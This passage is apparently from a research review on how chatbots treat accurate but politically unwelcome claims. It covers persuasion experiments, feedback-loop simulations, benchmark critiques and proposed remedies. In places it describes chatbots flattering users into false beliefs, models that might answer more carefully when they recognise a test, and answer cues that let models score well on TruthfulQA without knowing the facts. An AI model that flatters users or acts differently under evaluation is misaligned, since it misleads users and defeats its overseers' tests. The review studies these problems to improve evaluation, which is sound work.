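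Participants generally moved towards the chatbot's side, even when it opposed their own party. After talking to the conservative version, Democrats cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. After talking to the liberal version, Republicans cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. Participants who recognized the bias moved as much as those who didn't, but people who said they knew more about AI moved slightly less.

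On topics that liberals usually support, however, the liberal version of the model moved people no further than the neutral one, because the neutral one also shifted both parties in that direction. Republicans didn't become significantly more supportive of conservative topics after talking to the conservative version, perhaps because they already supported them. The experiment measured opinions and budget choices immediately after a conversation on the subject, so it can't show how long the changes lasted or whether anyone came to believe something false.

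For the opinion task, Fisher and colleagues chose obscure topics partly to limit the influence of existing views. A slant might therefore have less effect on questions that many people already have beliefs about, such as whether crime rose. But the slant also changed choices in the budget task, which covered familiar subjects.

### Corrections from congenial and uncongenial chatbots

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested factual claims more directly by having 705 Americans rate their trust in political headlines on a five-point scale, check the headlines with a chatbot, and rate them again. The chatbots used GPT-5.1 with instructions to reflect a left- or right-leaning outlook, and drew on news outlets from that side, such as Mother Jones or Breitbart. They also consulted fact-checking sites where possible, and most of their verdicts were correct.

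In the first of two studies, each participant used both chatbots. In the second, participants chose one. The table shows the average change in trust.

| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
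| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

A wrong verdict on a true headline lowered people's trust in it about as much as a correct verdict raised it. Wrongly endorsing a false headline had a smaller effect. Even the verdict "unverifiable" reduced trust in true headlines in the first study, though not in the second. If general-purpose chatbots affect people in the same way, a model that has learned to reject unwelcome truths could do more harm than one that has learned to accept popular falsehoods. However, the researchers did not assign the errors at random, and headlines the chatbot got wrong may also have been easier for people to doubt.

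The chatbot's politics made little difference overall. Correct verdicts reduced trust in false headlines regardless of how far participants thought the chatbot was from their own views. The exception was true headlines that favoured the other side, which are similar to the accurate but unwelcome claims this report covers. In the first study, trust in these rose less when the chatbot seemed politically distant than when it seemed moderately close. Chatbots that seemed very close had no clear advantage over moderately close ones, so when a chatbot presents an unwelcome fact, not seeming hostile may matter more than seeming to be an ally.

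Good evidence seems to matter more than who presents it. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, 955 people discussed a conspiracy theory or another unfounded belief with a model that used facts to argue against it. Their confidence in the belief fell significantly, and by a similar amount whether the researchers described the model as an AI tool or a human expert. So people will accept corrections from a chatbot, at least during an experiment, but elsewhere they may choose a chatbot that doesn't correct them.

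### When people choose chatbots by their politics

Törnberg and colleagues argue that user feedback could create a "centrifugal alignment spiral", in which users choose a model that suits their politics, the model learns from their feedback, and the changed model attracts more users like them.

Heseltine and colleagues had 1,884 Americans evaluate answers from four AI systems and later choose a system for a task that paid for accuracy. Some participants saw brand names and others saw neutral labels. Democrats' and Republicans' choices differed by 10.3 percentage points in the initial task and 19.9 points in the later, paid one.

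Overall, 71% returned to a model they had previously preferred, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The rate was about 77% with brand names and 65% without, so brand attachment can explain only part of it. People may also have returned because they thought the model was good.

Participants' choice of chatbot followed their politics more closely in the second fact-checking study by He and colleagues, where they could see which news outlets each chatbot used. The left-leaning chatbot was chosen by 89% of liberals, and the right-leaning one by 64% of conservatives. Three-quarters of moderates also chose the left-leaning chatbot, so its audience was politically broader.

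The second step, from feedback to model, rests on the fine-tuning experiments with simulated raters. To see what might happen if both steps repeated, Törnberg and colleagues built a simulation with 5,000 users and four models. It places everyone on a line from −1 (left) to +1 (right). The users cluster around −0.4 and +0.4 and never change their views, and the models start near the centre. Each of 100 rounds has three stages:

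1. Every user chooses a model, with a preference for one that is politically close.
2. Users give feedback that reflects their own position, plus some random noise.
3. Each model moves towards the average feedback from its own users, while a second force pulls it back to the centre.

The update in the third stage is:

new position = old position + η × (average feedback − old position) − λ × old position

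Here η is how strongly the model responds to feedback, and λ is how strongly it is pulled to the centre. In the main simulation, η is 0.05 and λ is 0.01. Suppose a model at 0.10 has users who average 0.32. Feedback moves it right by 0.011 and the pull to the centre moves it back by 0.001, so it ends the round at 0.11. If its audience stayed the same, it would eventually settle at about 0.27.

A third number, α, represents how much users care about political closeness. At α = 4, a user choosing between two models picks the politically closer one 60% of the time if it is closer by 0.1.

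### The conditions for divergence

In the main simulation, small initial differences between models grew and persisted, and each model's audience became more one-sided. The models' starting and final positions had a correlation of 0.974, so they largely kept their original order. A model that began slightly to the left almost always ended up further left, although no simulated company had intended this.

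Two checks confirm that the divergence depends on models learning from their own users. Shuffling feedback among the models, while letting users choose as before, largely prevented divergence. So did giving every model the same pooled feedback. A stronger pull to the centre also reduced divergence, while users' tendency to return to the same model increased it.

The equations show why the outcome depends on α. When the models are still close together, a model's average user is about 0.41α times as far from the centre as the model is, where 0.41 is the average user's distance from the centre. Feedback pushes the model outward only if 0.41α is greater than 1, and it overcomes the central pull only if 0.41α is greater than 1 + λ/η. With the main simulation's settings, this requires α to be above about 2.9.

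At α = 4, for example, a model at 0.05 attracts users whose average position is about 0.08, and its distance from the centre grows by about 2% per round. At α = 2, the same model's users average only 0.04, and it drifts back to the centre.

The model-choice experiment doesn't determine which of these cases is realistic. A large gap between the parties' choices could mean that people care a great deal about small political differences or only moderately about larger ones. Törnberg and colleagues estimated α for both observed gaps under two assumptions about how different the models seemed, and got values of roughly 1, 2, 2 and 4. Only the highest, which the main simulation uses, exceeds the threshold. The researchers acknowledge that this value is near the upper end of their range and that plausible scenarios fall on both sides of the threshold.

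The threshold for α also depends on the intensity of training. The milder fine-tuning runs correspond to an η of about 0.018, which would raise it to about 3.8. Increasing the central pull to 0.05 in the main simulation would raise the threshold to about 4.9, and the models would then converge.

The participants chose among existing AI systems, not between models that had diverged because of partisan feedback, so nobody knows whether users would notice such differences and switch models. Törnberg and colleagues propose testing this with a blinded experiment in which people choose between the team's Democratic- and Republican-trained copies of a model. The simulation also assumes that companies train each model mainly on its own users' feedback, and its rounds don't correspond to any particular length of time.

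The simulation also does not include facts. Its central pull represents whatever keeps models alike, and the centre is not necessarily the truth. For a factual question, such as whether crime fell, a developer would need to pull models towards the evidence.

### Belief spirals and lock-in

A different simulation, in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), keeps the chatbot fixed and lets the user's beliefs change. The user starts undecided between a true and a false hypothesis and talks to the chatbot for 100 rounds. The chatbot validates the user's current view with probability π and otherwise responds impartially. The user follows the rules of probability perfectly but doesn't know that the chatbot is sycophantic. The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations for each value of π and compared the results with those for an impartial chatbot.

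In sample conversations at π = 0.8, some users quickly became confident of the truth, while others became just as confident of the falsehood. A simplified version shows how this happens when impartial evidence supports the truth 60% of the time and the user already leans towards the falsehood. At π = 0.8, only a fifth of the responses are impartial, so the user hears support for the truth only 12% of the time. The other 88% of responses support the falsehood, and the user treats them as genuine evidence and becomes more certain of the error. In this version, any π above one-sixth pushes a mistaken user further from the truth on average.

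The researchers also simulated a chatbot that makes up random responses instead of agreeable ones. If 80% of responses in the simplified version were replaced with random ones, 52% would still support the truth, so the user would learn slowly but in the right direction. Errors that follow the user's beliefs are therefore more dangerous than an equal number of random errors. Shuffling the feedback in the political simulation similarly breaks the connection that lets a small initial lean grow.

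The two simulations describe different kinds of persistence. A belief spiral can happen to one person in one conversation, without any retraining, and ends in a belief that is true or false. The chatbot in that simulation never learns from its user. In the political simulation, models stay different because each model's users keep choosing it and supplying the feedback that maintains the difference, which is a form of lock-in. Those users never learn from the models. If users and models learned from each other, a chatbot could persuade its users of a falsehood and then receive their approval for repeating it, but neither simulation tests this.

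Both leave out influences that could interrupt the process. The user in the belief spiral gets evidence only from the chatbot for 100 rounds and never becomes suspicious of it. A real person told by a chatbot that crime is rising can also read the news, talk to neighbours or ask a different chatbot.

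## How chatbot evaluations measure the problem

Many tests of chatbots' accuracy include only false claims. A chatbot can improve on such a test by rejecting more claims of every kind, so a good score doesn't show that it accepts accurate but unwelcome claims.

### Counting both errors

Suppose further training lowers the share of true claims a model accepts from 95% to 80%, and the share of false claims it accepts from 20% to 5%. Its error rate would fall by three-quarters on a test containing only false claims but quadruple on a test containing only true ones.

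Signal detection theory puts the two results together. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains, the theory describes a judge who says yes whenever the evidence passes some threshold. One number, d′, measures how well the judge separates true from false, and another, c, measures where the threshold sits:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

H is the share of true claims that the model accepts, and F is the share of false ones. The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 95% becomes about 1.64 and 5% becomes about −1.64. In this example, d′ is about 2.5 both before and after training, so the model's ability to tell true claims from false ones has not changed. But c has risen from −0.4 to +0.4, which means that it now takes more evidence for the model to accept any claim.

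How much this changes the chatbot's error rate depends on what share of users' claims are true. If half are true, the rate stays at 12.5%. If 90% are true, it nearly triples, from 6.5% to 18.5%.

The gap between the two acceptance rates also stays at 75 percentage points here. But the gap and d′ don't always change together, because d′ gives more weight to changes near 0% and 100%. If a model's acceptance rates fell from 90% and 20% to 75% and 5%, the gap would stay at 70 points while d′ rose from 2.1 to 2.3.

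If the true claims in a test are too easy, a model that is only more inclined to reject claims can appear better at telling true from false. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), models got almost every item of one type right, so differences in d′ reflected only their errors on the other type. If two models both accepted every true claim in a test, but one accepted 20% of the false claims and the other 5%, the second model's d′ would be 0.8 higher. That model might only be more inclined to reject claims, and the test would have no true claims hard enough to show this.

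### Popular misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The researchers tested a first batch on GPT-3 and discarded the questions it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Because the researchers had removed questions that GPT-3 consistently got right, the 58% is not an estimate of general accuracy.

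Lin and colleagues found that the largest models they tested were generally the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model gave a true but useless reply about glass, while the largest gave the answer "seven years of bad luck". They suggested that larger models are better at imitating human writing, including its misconceptions. A chatbot can therefore repeat a popular falsehood even without feedback from biased raters.

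That pattern has since reversed. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* reports that the most capable models now tend to score highest, and attributes this partly to post-training. Feedback can evidently teach a model to reject popular errors as well as to repeat them.

Many researchers have used a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a few simple rules could in theory pick the right answer 79.6% of the time with the question hidden. The benchmark's creators responded with a version that offers only two options. They also argued that models had not relied much on this flaw, since nearly all of them scored higher with two options than with more.

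*Judging by the cover*, an audit from September 2026, found that the two-option version still has clues in its wording. A flat negation such as "No" opens 25% of true answers and 6% of false ones. A simple classifier that used only features such as negation, hedging and length told true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time without seeing the questions. A model that had only learned to contradict people could therefore earn credit for truthfulness.

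The audit then removed 314 of the 790 answer pairs, which reduced the classifier's performance almost to chance. The ranking of 14 models stayed similar, with a correlation of 0.915, so the clues probably did not determine which models ranked highest.

### Fact-checked claims

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models from early 2025 or before on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked. The models had to give each claim one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The researchers scored the models from 0 to 1 using macro F1, which averages performance over the six ratings.

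Without web search or article summaries, standard models scored only 0.1 to 0.3. Versions that reasoned before answering scored 0.06 higher on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 but did not help Google's models, which rarely cited anything. Giving models summaries of PolitiFact's own articles produced the largest gains, and the best model then scored 0.90.

Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, though, and the right summary was among the six retrieved for 98% of claims, so a model could score well by finding and copying the verdict. Web search allowed the same shortcut, since 46% of answers from the search version of GPT-4o linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim. An earlier study, *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (2023), removed PolitiFact's pages from the search results, which better tests whether a model can weigh evidence for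 itself.

The low scores also partly reflect the six-point scale. Rating a "Mostly False" claim "False" counts as an error, just as rating it "True" does. DeVerna and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-3 was right about nearly 70% of PolitiFact claims when it only had to choose between true and false.

An average over six ratings also hides the direction of the mistakes. A model that rates every claim a step too harshly could score about the same as one that rates every claim a step too generously. But PolitiFact's archive contains both true and false claims, so researchers could count the two kinds of error separately using the answers these models have already given.

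### Questions that assume a falsehood

Some tests use questions that assume something false. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, 2025) used 1,104 questions in German that falsely placed politicians at a rival party's conference. One question was whether the audience had failed to applaud after Lars Klingbeil, a Social Democrat, gave a speech to the Christian Democrats. The researchers asked each question three times. GPT-4o rejected the false assumption in 84% of its answers, Llama 3 8B in 16% and Mistral 7B in 2%.

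GPT-4o seems to have relied heavily on plausibility. It rejected 94% of false assumptions about unlikely events, such as karaoke, but only 74% of those about ordinary events, such as speeches. It rejected about 91% of those about visits between the far-right AfD and another party, and 70% of those about visits between the two parties of the left. Judging by plausibility works well when every assumption is false. A model that judges this way would also reject surprising truths, but the test couldn't show this because it included no true assumptions.

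Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a February 2026 audit in which researchers asked six chatbots multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC stories. They then changed one detail in some of the questions so that the premise was false. Four leading models answered 88–96% of the unaltered questions correctly, but their accuracy on the altered ones ranged from 19% for GPT-5 to 70% for Grok 4.

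Noticing the false premise and answering correctly were separate skills. Gemini 3 Pro pointed out 80% of the false premises but answered only 55% of the questions correctly. Grok 4 pointed out 59% and still had the highest accuracy, because its searches often found the correct facts anyway. A test that scored only whether a chatbot objected to the premise would have ranked Gemini above Grok.

In nearly all of these tests, the chatbot answers a single question, so the tests miss chatbots that answer correctly at first but abandon that answer when a user keeps disagreeing.

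### NewsGuard's audits

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, runs the best-known recurring audit. For each edition of its *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts choose ten false claims spreading online and give every chatbot three prompts about each one. The neutral prompt is a question about the claim, the leading prompt is worded as if the claim were true, and the malicious prompt is designed to elicit misinformation. Analysts then record whether the chatbot debunked the claim, repeated it or did neither.

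According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), leading chatbots repeated false claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% of the time in August 2025. Over that year, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. The table adds results for July 2024 and July 2025, from MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation* and NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025).

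| Month | Repeated the claim | No response | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

The rate of false answers nearly doubled from August to August but fell by a third from July to July. Each edition uses only ten claims, so a few difficult ones can change the result substantially, and the near-doubling is weak evidence of a trend. Debunking became more common in both comparisons, and the decline in refusals is much too large to be explained by which claims were included.

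The figures for single chatbots are even less reliable, because each one answers only 30 prompts. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that Gemini's rate rose from 7% to 17%, or from two false answers to five. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports an overall rate of a little over 28% in January 2026.

Critics have objected that leading and malicious prompts are designed to provoke falsehoods. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* calls this "a feature, not a bug", because some users want their assumptions confirmed and some propagandists use chatbots to write. That is a good reason to test such prompts, but not to combine the results into one score. A chatbot that answered every neutral and leading question correctly and obeyed every malicious request would score 33%, even though its only fault would be writing falsehoods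 on request.

NewsGuard also says that anyone who repeats an audit weeks later should expect different results, because by then the chatbots can find new reporting and fact checks. Those don't always help, however, and the British fact-checking organization Full Fact (2026) found several models repeating misinformation both before and after it published articles about the claims.

In a July 2026 test for NPR, six popular chatbots answered 30 neutral and leading questions about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. The test, described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), left out malicious prompts. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. NPR also ran the questions through ordinary search engines, and the chatbots left false stories unchallenged less often than the search results did. Few other audits include such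 a baseline, and without one it is hard to say whether a chatbot's failure rate should worry people who would otherwise use a search engine.

None of these audits can isolate the effect of feedback. NewsGuard blames the rise in false answers on web search, which exposed chatbots to unreliable sites. A chatbot trained on feedback from well-chosen raters but given poor search results could fail as often as one trained on feedback from biased raters.

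### Developers' tests of even-handedness

Developers' own tests measure political bias more than factual errors. In October 2025, OpenAI published an evaluation with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with wording that ranges from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. An AI grader checks the replies for five faults: presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, amplifying the user's slant, dismissing the user's view, and refusing without good reason. A month later, Anthropic published a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts. Each pair makes the same request from opposite political sides, such as asking for an argument for one party's health policy and then for the other's. A grader checks whether the two replies are equally thorough and helpful, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the model refuses.

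Equal treatment is a reasonable goal for arguments about values but a poor one for facts. If one user asks for an essay on why violent crime fell in 2024 and another asks for one on why it rose, an accurate chatbot should help the first and correct the second. A chatbot that told both users that the figures are disputed would look even-handed. Both companies score refusals separately, which catches a chatbot that is balanced only because it declines everything, but not one that gives vague answers.

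### Splitting claims by who dislikes them

A test that counts both errors can still miss political bias if it reports only totals. The table compares two hypothetical models. The slanted one treats claims as a model might after training on feedback mostly from Republicans.

| Claims accepted | Neutral model | Slanted model |
|---|---|---|
| True, unwelcome to Republicans | 85% | 75% |
| True, unwelcome to Democrats | 85% | 95% |
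| False, popular with Republicans | 15% | 25% |
| False, popular with Democrats | 15% | 5% |
| All true claims | 85% | 85% |
| All false claims | 15% | 15% |

The totals are identical. The slanted model's discernment is also the same, with a d′ of 2.3 for both claims that suit Republicans and claims that suit Democrats. Only its threshold, c, differs, at −0.5 for claims that suit Republicans and +0.5 for claims that suit Democrats. A model trained on mostly Democratic feedback could show the reverse.

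To detect this, a test would need true and false claims on both sides, matched in topic, wording and difficulty. Researchers would first have to poll the public to learn which claims each party rejects, and poll again whenever they repeated the test, because such beliefs change. They would ask about each claim both neutrally and with a user stating a belief about it. Raters' preference for answers that match their own beliefs should distort responses to the neutral questions, while sycophancy should distort responses to users who state a belief. Researchers would record noncommittal answers separately.

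Crime statistics provide a nearly ready-made pair of test claims. "Violent crime fell" is true for both 2024 and 2026, but it is less welcome to Republicans for 2024 and to Democrats for 2026. Both claims use the same wording and rest on the same kind of evidence. The pair is uneven, though, because the parties' beliefs about crime differed by about 60 points in 2024 and only 10 in 2026.

With 100 claims in each group, such a test could clearly distinguish the 20-point difference in the table from chance. Real effects may be smaller, as they were in the training experiments that used real people's reactions. If acceptance rates are around 85%, reliably detecting a three-point difference would take about 2,200 claims in each group. Testing a model on the same claims before and after training would take fewer, because the difficulty of each claim would cancel out.

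### Who decides what is true

Each of these tests needs an answer key, which people can dispute. Lin and colleagues asked two outsiders to check the key for TruthfulQA. One disagreed with 7% of a sample of the answers. The other answered 250 questions, and the researchers marked 6% of those answers false. The 94% human score comes from this second check, so some of the apparent human error may be error in the key. Lin and colleagues suspect that the outsiders made some of the mistakes, and note that most differences between models were larger than 7%.

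The answer key is least certain when the facts are still emerging. *Stochastic lies* asked three chatbots in October 2023 about Russian disinformation on the war in Ukraine, and compared their answers with a baseline from three experts. The experts accepted any figure from 120,000 to 240,000 for the number of Russian soldiers killed, based on Western media reports and Ukrainian claims. The researchers acknowledge that there was no consensus. A chatbot that gave a lower figure would get the same score whether it was repeating propaganda or relying on a more cautious source.

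Unwelcome claims make this problem worse, because people who reject a claim often distrust the institution that vouches for it. Evaluators could keep only the claims on which fact-checkers of different political leanings agree, but that would discard many of the claims that matter most here. If evaluators used claims that a published record can settle, and named the record, sceptics could at least see what they would have to reject.

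The selection of claims can bias a test even when every verdict is right. Suppose that 70% of one party's checked claims are false and 40% of the other's are. On a test with equal numbers of claims from each party, a model that rejected everything from the first and accepted everything from the second would be right 65% of the time, without knowing any of the facts. DeVerna and colleagues told the models who had made each claim, so the models could have used this shortcut. Similarly, a chatbot could pass NPR's test by rejecting any story that suits Russia, China or Iran.

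DeVerna and colleagues acknowledge that results based only on PolitiFact may not hold for other fact-checkers. They also found that the GPT models with web search tended to cite left-leaning sources, even when the researchers excluded PolitiFact. Nearly 99% of the sources were credible by NewsGuard's ratings, according to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. The researchers could not tell whether the lean came from the models, their search tools or a real link between accuracy and political leaning among news sites.

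### Refusals and caveats

Evaluators score refusals differently. Lin and colleagues count "No comment" as truthful because it asserts nothing false, while NewsGuard counts it as a failure. A chatbot that debunks 50 of 100 false claims, repeats 20 and declines to discuss 30 would score 80% under the first rule and 50% under the second. If evaluators excluded refusals, it would score 71%.

Each rule for scoring refusals fits what its evaluators wanted to measure. Lin and colleagues wanted to measure falsehoods, and they scored informativeness separately. The best model's answers were both true and informative only 21% of the time, compared with 87% for the human participant. NewsGuard wants to know whether a user leaves with the truth. When a fact is unwelcome, refusing to answer is one way of discounting it, so evaluators should report refusals separately instead of choosing either rule.

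In NewsGuard's audits, false answers rose from 26% of the prompts that chatbots answered in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025, a much smaller increase than the headline figure. Some of this increase may have occurred because chatbots declined the hardest questions in 2024 and answered them in 2025.

Answers with caveats are harder to score. When NPR asked about a false story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the story to a French magazine that had never published it. It did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation, so a reader who stopped after the first would have believed the story. NPR did not count such mixed answers as successes. Google objected to the method, arguing that many of the supposed failures gave users useful context and links.

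### AI graders

Large tests depend on AI graders, which may share the biases of the models they grade. If the grader and the chatbot had both learned from similar ratings that crime rose in 2024, the grader would mark the chatbot's false answer correct. To check for this, Anthropic compared its usual grader with another Claude model and with GPT-5, and found that they mostly agreed. The Stanford HAI audit reports that its rankings of chatbots held steady across three AI graders.

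Agreement among several grader models rules out a quirk of one grader, but they could still all share a bias, especially when their developers use similar data and methods. A written answer key helps more, because the grader then only has to decide whether a reply matches the key. Bias remains a risk in judgements that no key can settle, such as whether two political essays are equally good.

### Wording and chance

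A chatbot can give different answers to the same question. *Stochastic lies* tested each chatbot four times on each of 28 prompts and found that accuracy could vary by more than 50% between runs. Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) report in *AI Misinformation Monitor* that results also varied by language, with chatbots failing more than half the time in Russian and in Chinese and doing better in English.

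Wording affects a model's threshold more than its discernment. *Represented but misread* (2026) deliberately pushed models towards one response or the other. The threshold moved reliably in all 14 comparisons where it had room to move, while discernment changed reliably in only three. A model's level of suspicion therefore depends on the prompt, and a prompt that opens with "You are a fact-checker" might make almost any model look sceptical. Comparing two versions of a model means little unless both are given the same prompts.

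The same prompt can affect the base and trained versions of a model differently. When *Represented but misread* gave models information about how common each answer was, the base models adjusted too little, while two of the trained models adjusted too much. Testing several wordings would show whether a rise in suspicion after training occurs across wordings or depends on one phrase.

### When the test is recognizable

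Companies can fix the specific answers a test exposes. After NPR shared failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them, and Google said it had updated some of its responses. Anyone who reran the same questions would find an improvement, even if the products were no more accurate about anything else. NewsGuard avoids this problem by using new claims in each edition, but this makes one edition hard to compare with the next.

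A model might also recognize the style of a test without having seen the questions. One of NPR's questions, "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?", looks like a trap, and in a test that uses only false stories, the safe response is always to object. Mixing in true versions would remove that advantage. Russia did shell the monastery, so a chatbot that objected to "Why did Russia bomb the monastery?" would be rejecting a true claim, an error that most of these tests can't record. True versions would not help if a model answered more carefully whenever a question looked like a test. To check for that, evaluators would need to compare its test answers with its answers to similar questions in ordinary conversations, which usually only the developer can see.

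## Tests of remedies

Developers can try to correct rater bias while people are judging answers, when they turn those judgements into training data, in the reward itself, or in the finished chatbot's prompt. These attempts also test whether biased ratings cause a model's errors, because if they do, better ratings should reduce those errors. But a remedy can make a chatbot treat political camps alike without making it more accurate. Pooling raters' feedback, for example, would not make the chatbot more accurate on a question that most of the public gets wrong.

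### Letting raters hear a debate

Raters might judge a disputed claim better after hearing the case for each side. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 34 people who held mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They judged claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles. The paper's example of a tricky claim is that homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical ones, which a strong supporter of masks could get wrong.

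Each participant first gave a verdict. Two copies of GPT-4o then argued for opposite answers over three rounds, citing sources and answering the participant's questions. The participant then gave a final verdict. In other sessions, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for one answer, which was correct about half the time. The table shows how often the verdicts were right.

| Participants | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
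|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about seven points. The paper's headline figures instead compare accuracy after a debate with accuracy after consulting a single adviser, giving debate an advantage of 15.2 points among mainstream participants and 4.7 among sceptics. The mainstream figure is about twice that group's actual gain from debate because the single adviser made their accuracy worse. The 4.7-point advantage among sceptics was not statistically significant.

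A lone adviser was persuasive even when it was wrong, though somewhat more so when it was right. When it argued against a participant's first verdict, the participant switched about half the time if that verdict was correct and three-quarters of the time if it was wrong. A rater who reads one persuasive answer with nobody to contest it is in much the same position.

A seven-point gain could matter a good deal in training because optimization magnifies differences in ratings. If debate lowered the false answer's share of votes from 59% to 52% in the worked example with 70% believers, a β of 5 would produce the false answer 39% of the time instead of 73%. That is still worse than the 30% before training because the false answer keeps a slim majority of votes. Rahman and colleagues did not train a model on the verdicts, so this effect is only a theoretical prediction.

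Debate reversed 62% of the wrong verdicts participants had given with low confidence, but only 33% of those given with high confidence. Sceptics and other participants started with nearly equal accuracy, so a person's general outlook on COVID-19 did little to predict how accurately they would judge these claims. The published results don't separate claims unwelcome to sceptics from claims unwelcome to everyone else. Much of the gain may therefore have come from claims that were obscure rather than unwelcome.

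Ordinary raters already see two competing answers, and the study had no group that only read one argument for each side, so it is unclear how much the debating added. Debate is also slow. Sessions averaged about 11 minutes, and the 15,000 comparisons that Sharma and colleagues analysed would have taken about 2,750 hours at that rate.

### Discounting biased comparisons

A developer who can't improve the raters' judgement can give less weight to the choices that look biased. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, did this by adding a weight, w, to the Bradley-Terry formula:

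P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(w × (r(B) − r(A))))

When w is 1, this is the usual formula. When w is near 0, it gives each answer about an even chance whatever the scores, so the rater's choice teaches the reward model very little. An AI judge estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, and the weight falls as D rises:

w = 1 / (1 + exp(k × (D − θ)))

Here θ is the value of D at which the weight is one half, and k controls how steeply it falls. With θ at 0.5 and k at 10, a choice that the judge considers 90% likely to be biased gets a weight of 0.018, and one that it considers 10% likely to be biased gets 0.982. The judge assesses the answer the rater chose, not the question, so a rater who avoids a common trap keeps almost full influence. (Horter and colleagues call the weight β, but it is not the optimization pressure.)

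The researchers tested the method on questions designed to provoke well-known mistakes. In one, people read about Linda, a bright philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, and most decide that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The researchers simulated raters who often chose the biased answer, then used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Before this training, the model had answered 42.4% of the test questions correctly.

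| Biased choices for each correct one | Correct after ordinary training | Correct after weighted training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

In the second row, ordinary training amplified the raters' errors. A quarter of the simulated raters' choices were correct, but the trained model was correct less than 2% of the time. With weighting, the same data made the model better than it had been before training. Its TruthfulQA score fell by half a point, which was not statistically significant.

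This remedy improves accuracy only where the judge can recognize the bias. For the 21 kinds of bias that the judge identified more than 85% of the time, weighting raised accuracy by over 80 points compared with ordinary training. For the four that it identified less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. Horter and colleagues note that a poor judge did no harm, but ordinary training had left the model almost always wrong, so its accuracy could hardly have fallen further. The judge also had help from 20 labelled examples of each bias, which the researchers used to find the kinds it consistently misjudged and reverse its scores for those.

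A judge can spot the error in the Linda problem by logic alone, but it can't tell whether a vote for "crime rose" is a mistake without knowing that crime fell. A judge that believed crime rose would discount the correct votes. A developer with a judge that reliably knows the facts could use it to label the answers directly and leave raters to assess clarity and tone. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a model overrule people's choices risks paternalism. Their defense is that psychologists have documented these particular errors for decades, but no such record exists for most political disputes.

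### Rewarding answers that both sides accept

Instead of guessing which raters are biased, a developer could reward only the answers that people with opposing views both like. Community Notes, the system in which volunteers on X write and rate corrections to posts, uses this principle. Its published algorithm explains each rating of a note as a sum:

rating = average + rater's leniency + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

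If one camp likes a Community Note and the other dislikes it, the scoring model's viewpoint term accounts for most of the note's ratings and its quality score stays low. X shows a note to everyone only if its score is high enough, which usually requires approval from people who tend to disagree. In 2025, researchers including members of the Community Notes team proposed training language models to write notes that would earn such approval. Bakker and colleagues had fine-tuned a model in 2022 to write statements that people with differing preferences could agree on, though their goal was consensus on opinions rather than accuracy.

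A rule like this stops one party from dictating the answer, but it doesn't favour the truth when one party is more misinformed than the other. Suppose a company scored each answer by its approval rate in whichever party liked it less, and raters held the beliefs that Gallup recorded in 2024 and approved only the answer nearer their own view. "Crime fell" would score 10, because 71% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans would approve it. "Crime rose" would score 29, because 29% of Democrats and 90% of Republicans would approve it. If 60% of each party would also accept a reply that the figures are disputed, that reply would score 60, higher than either answer.

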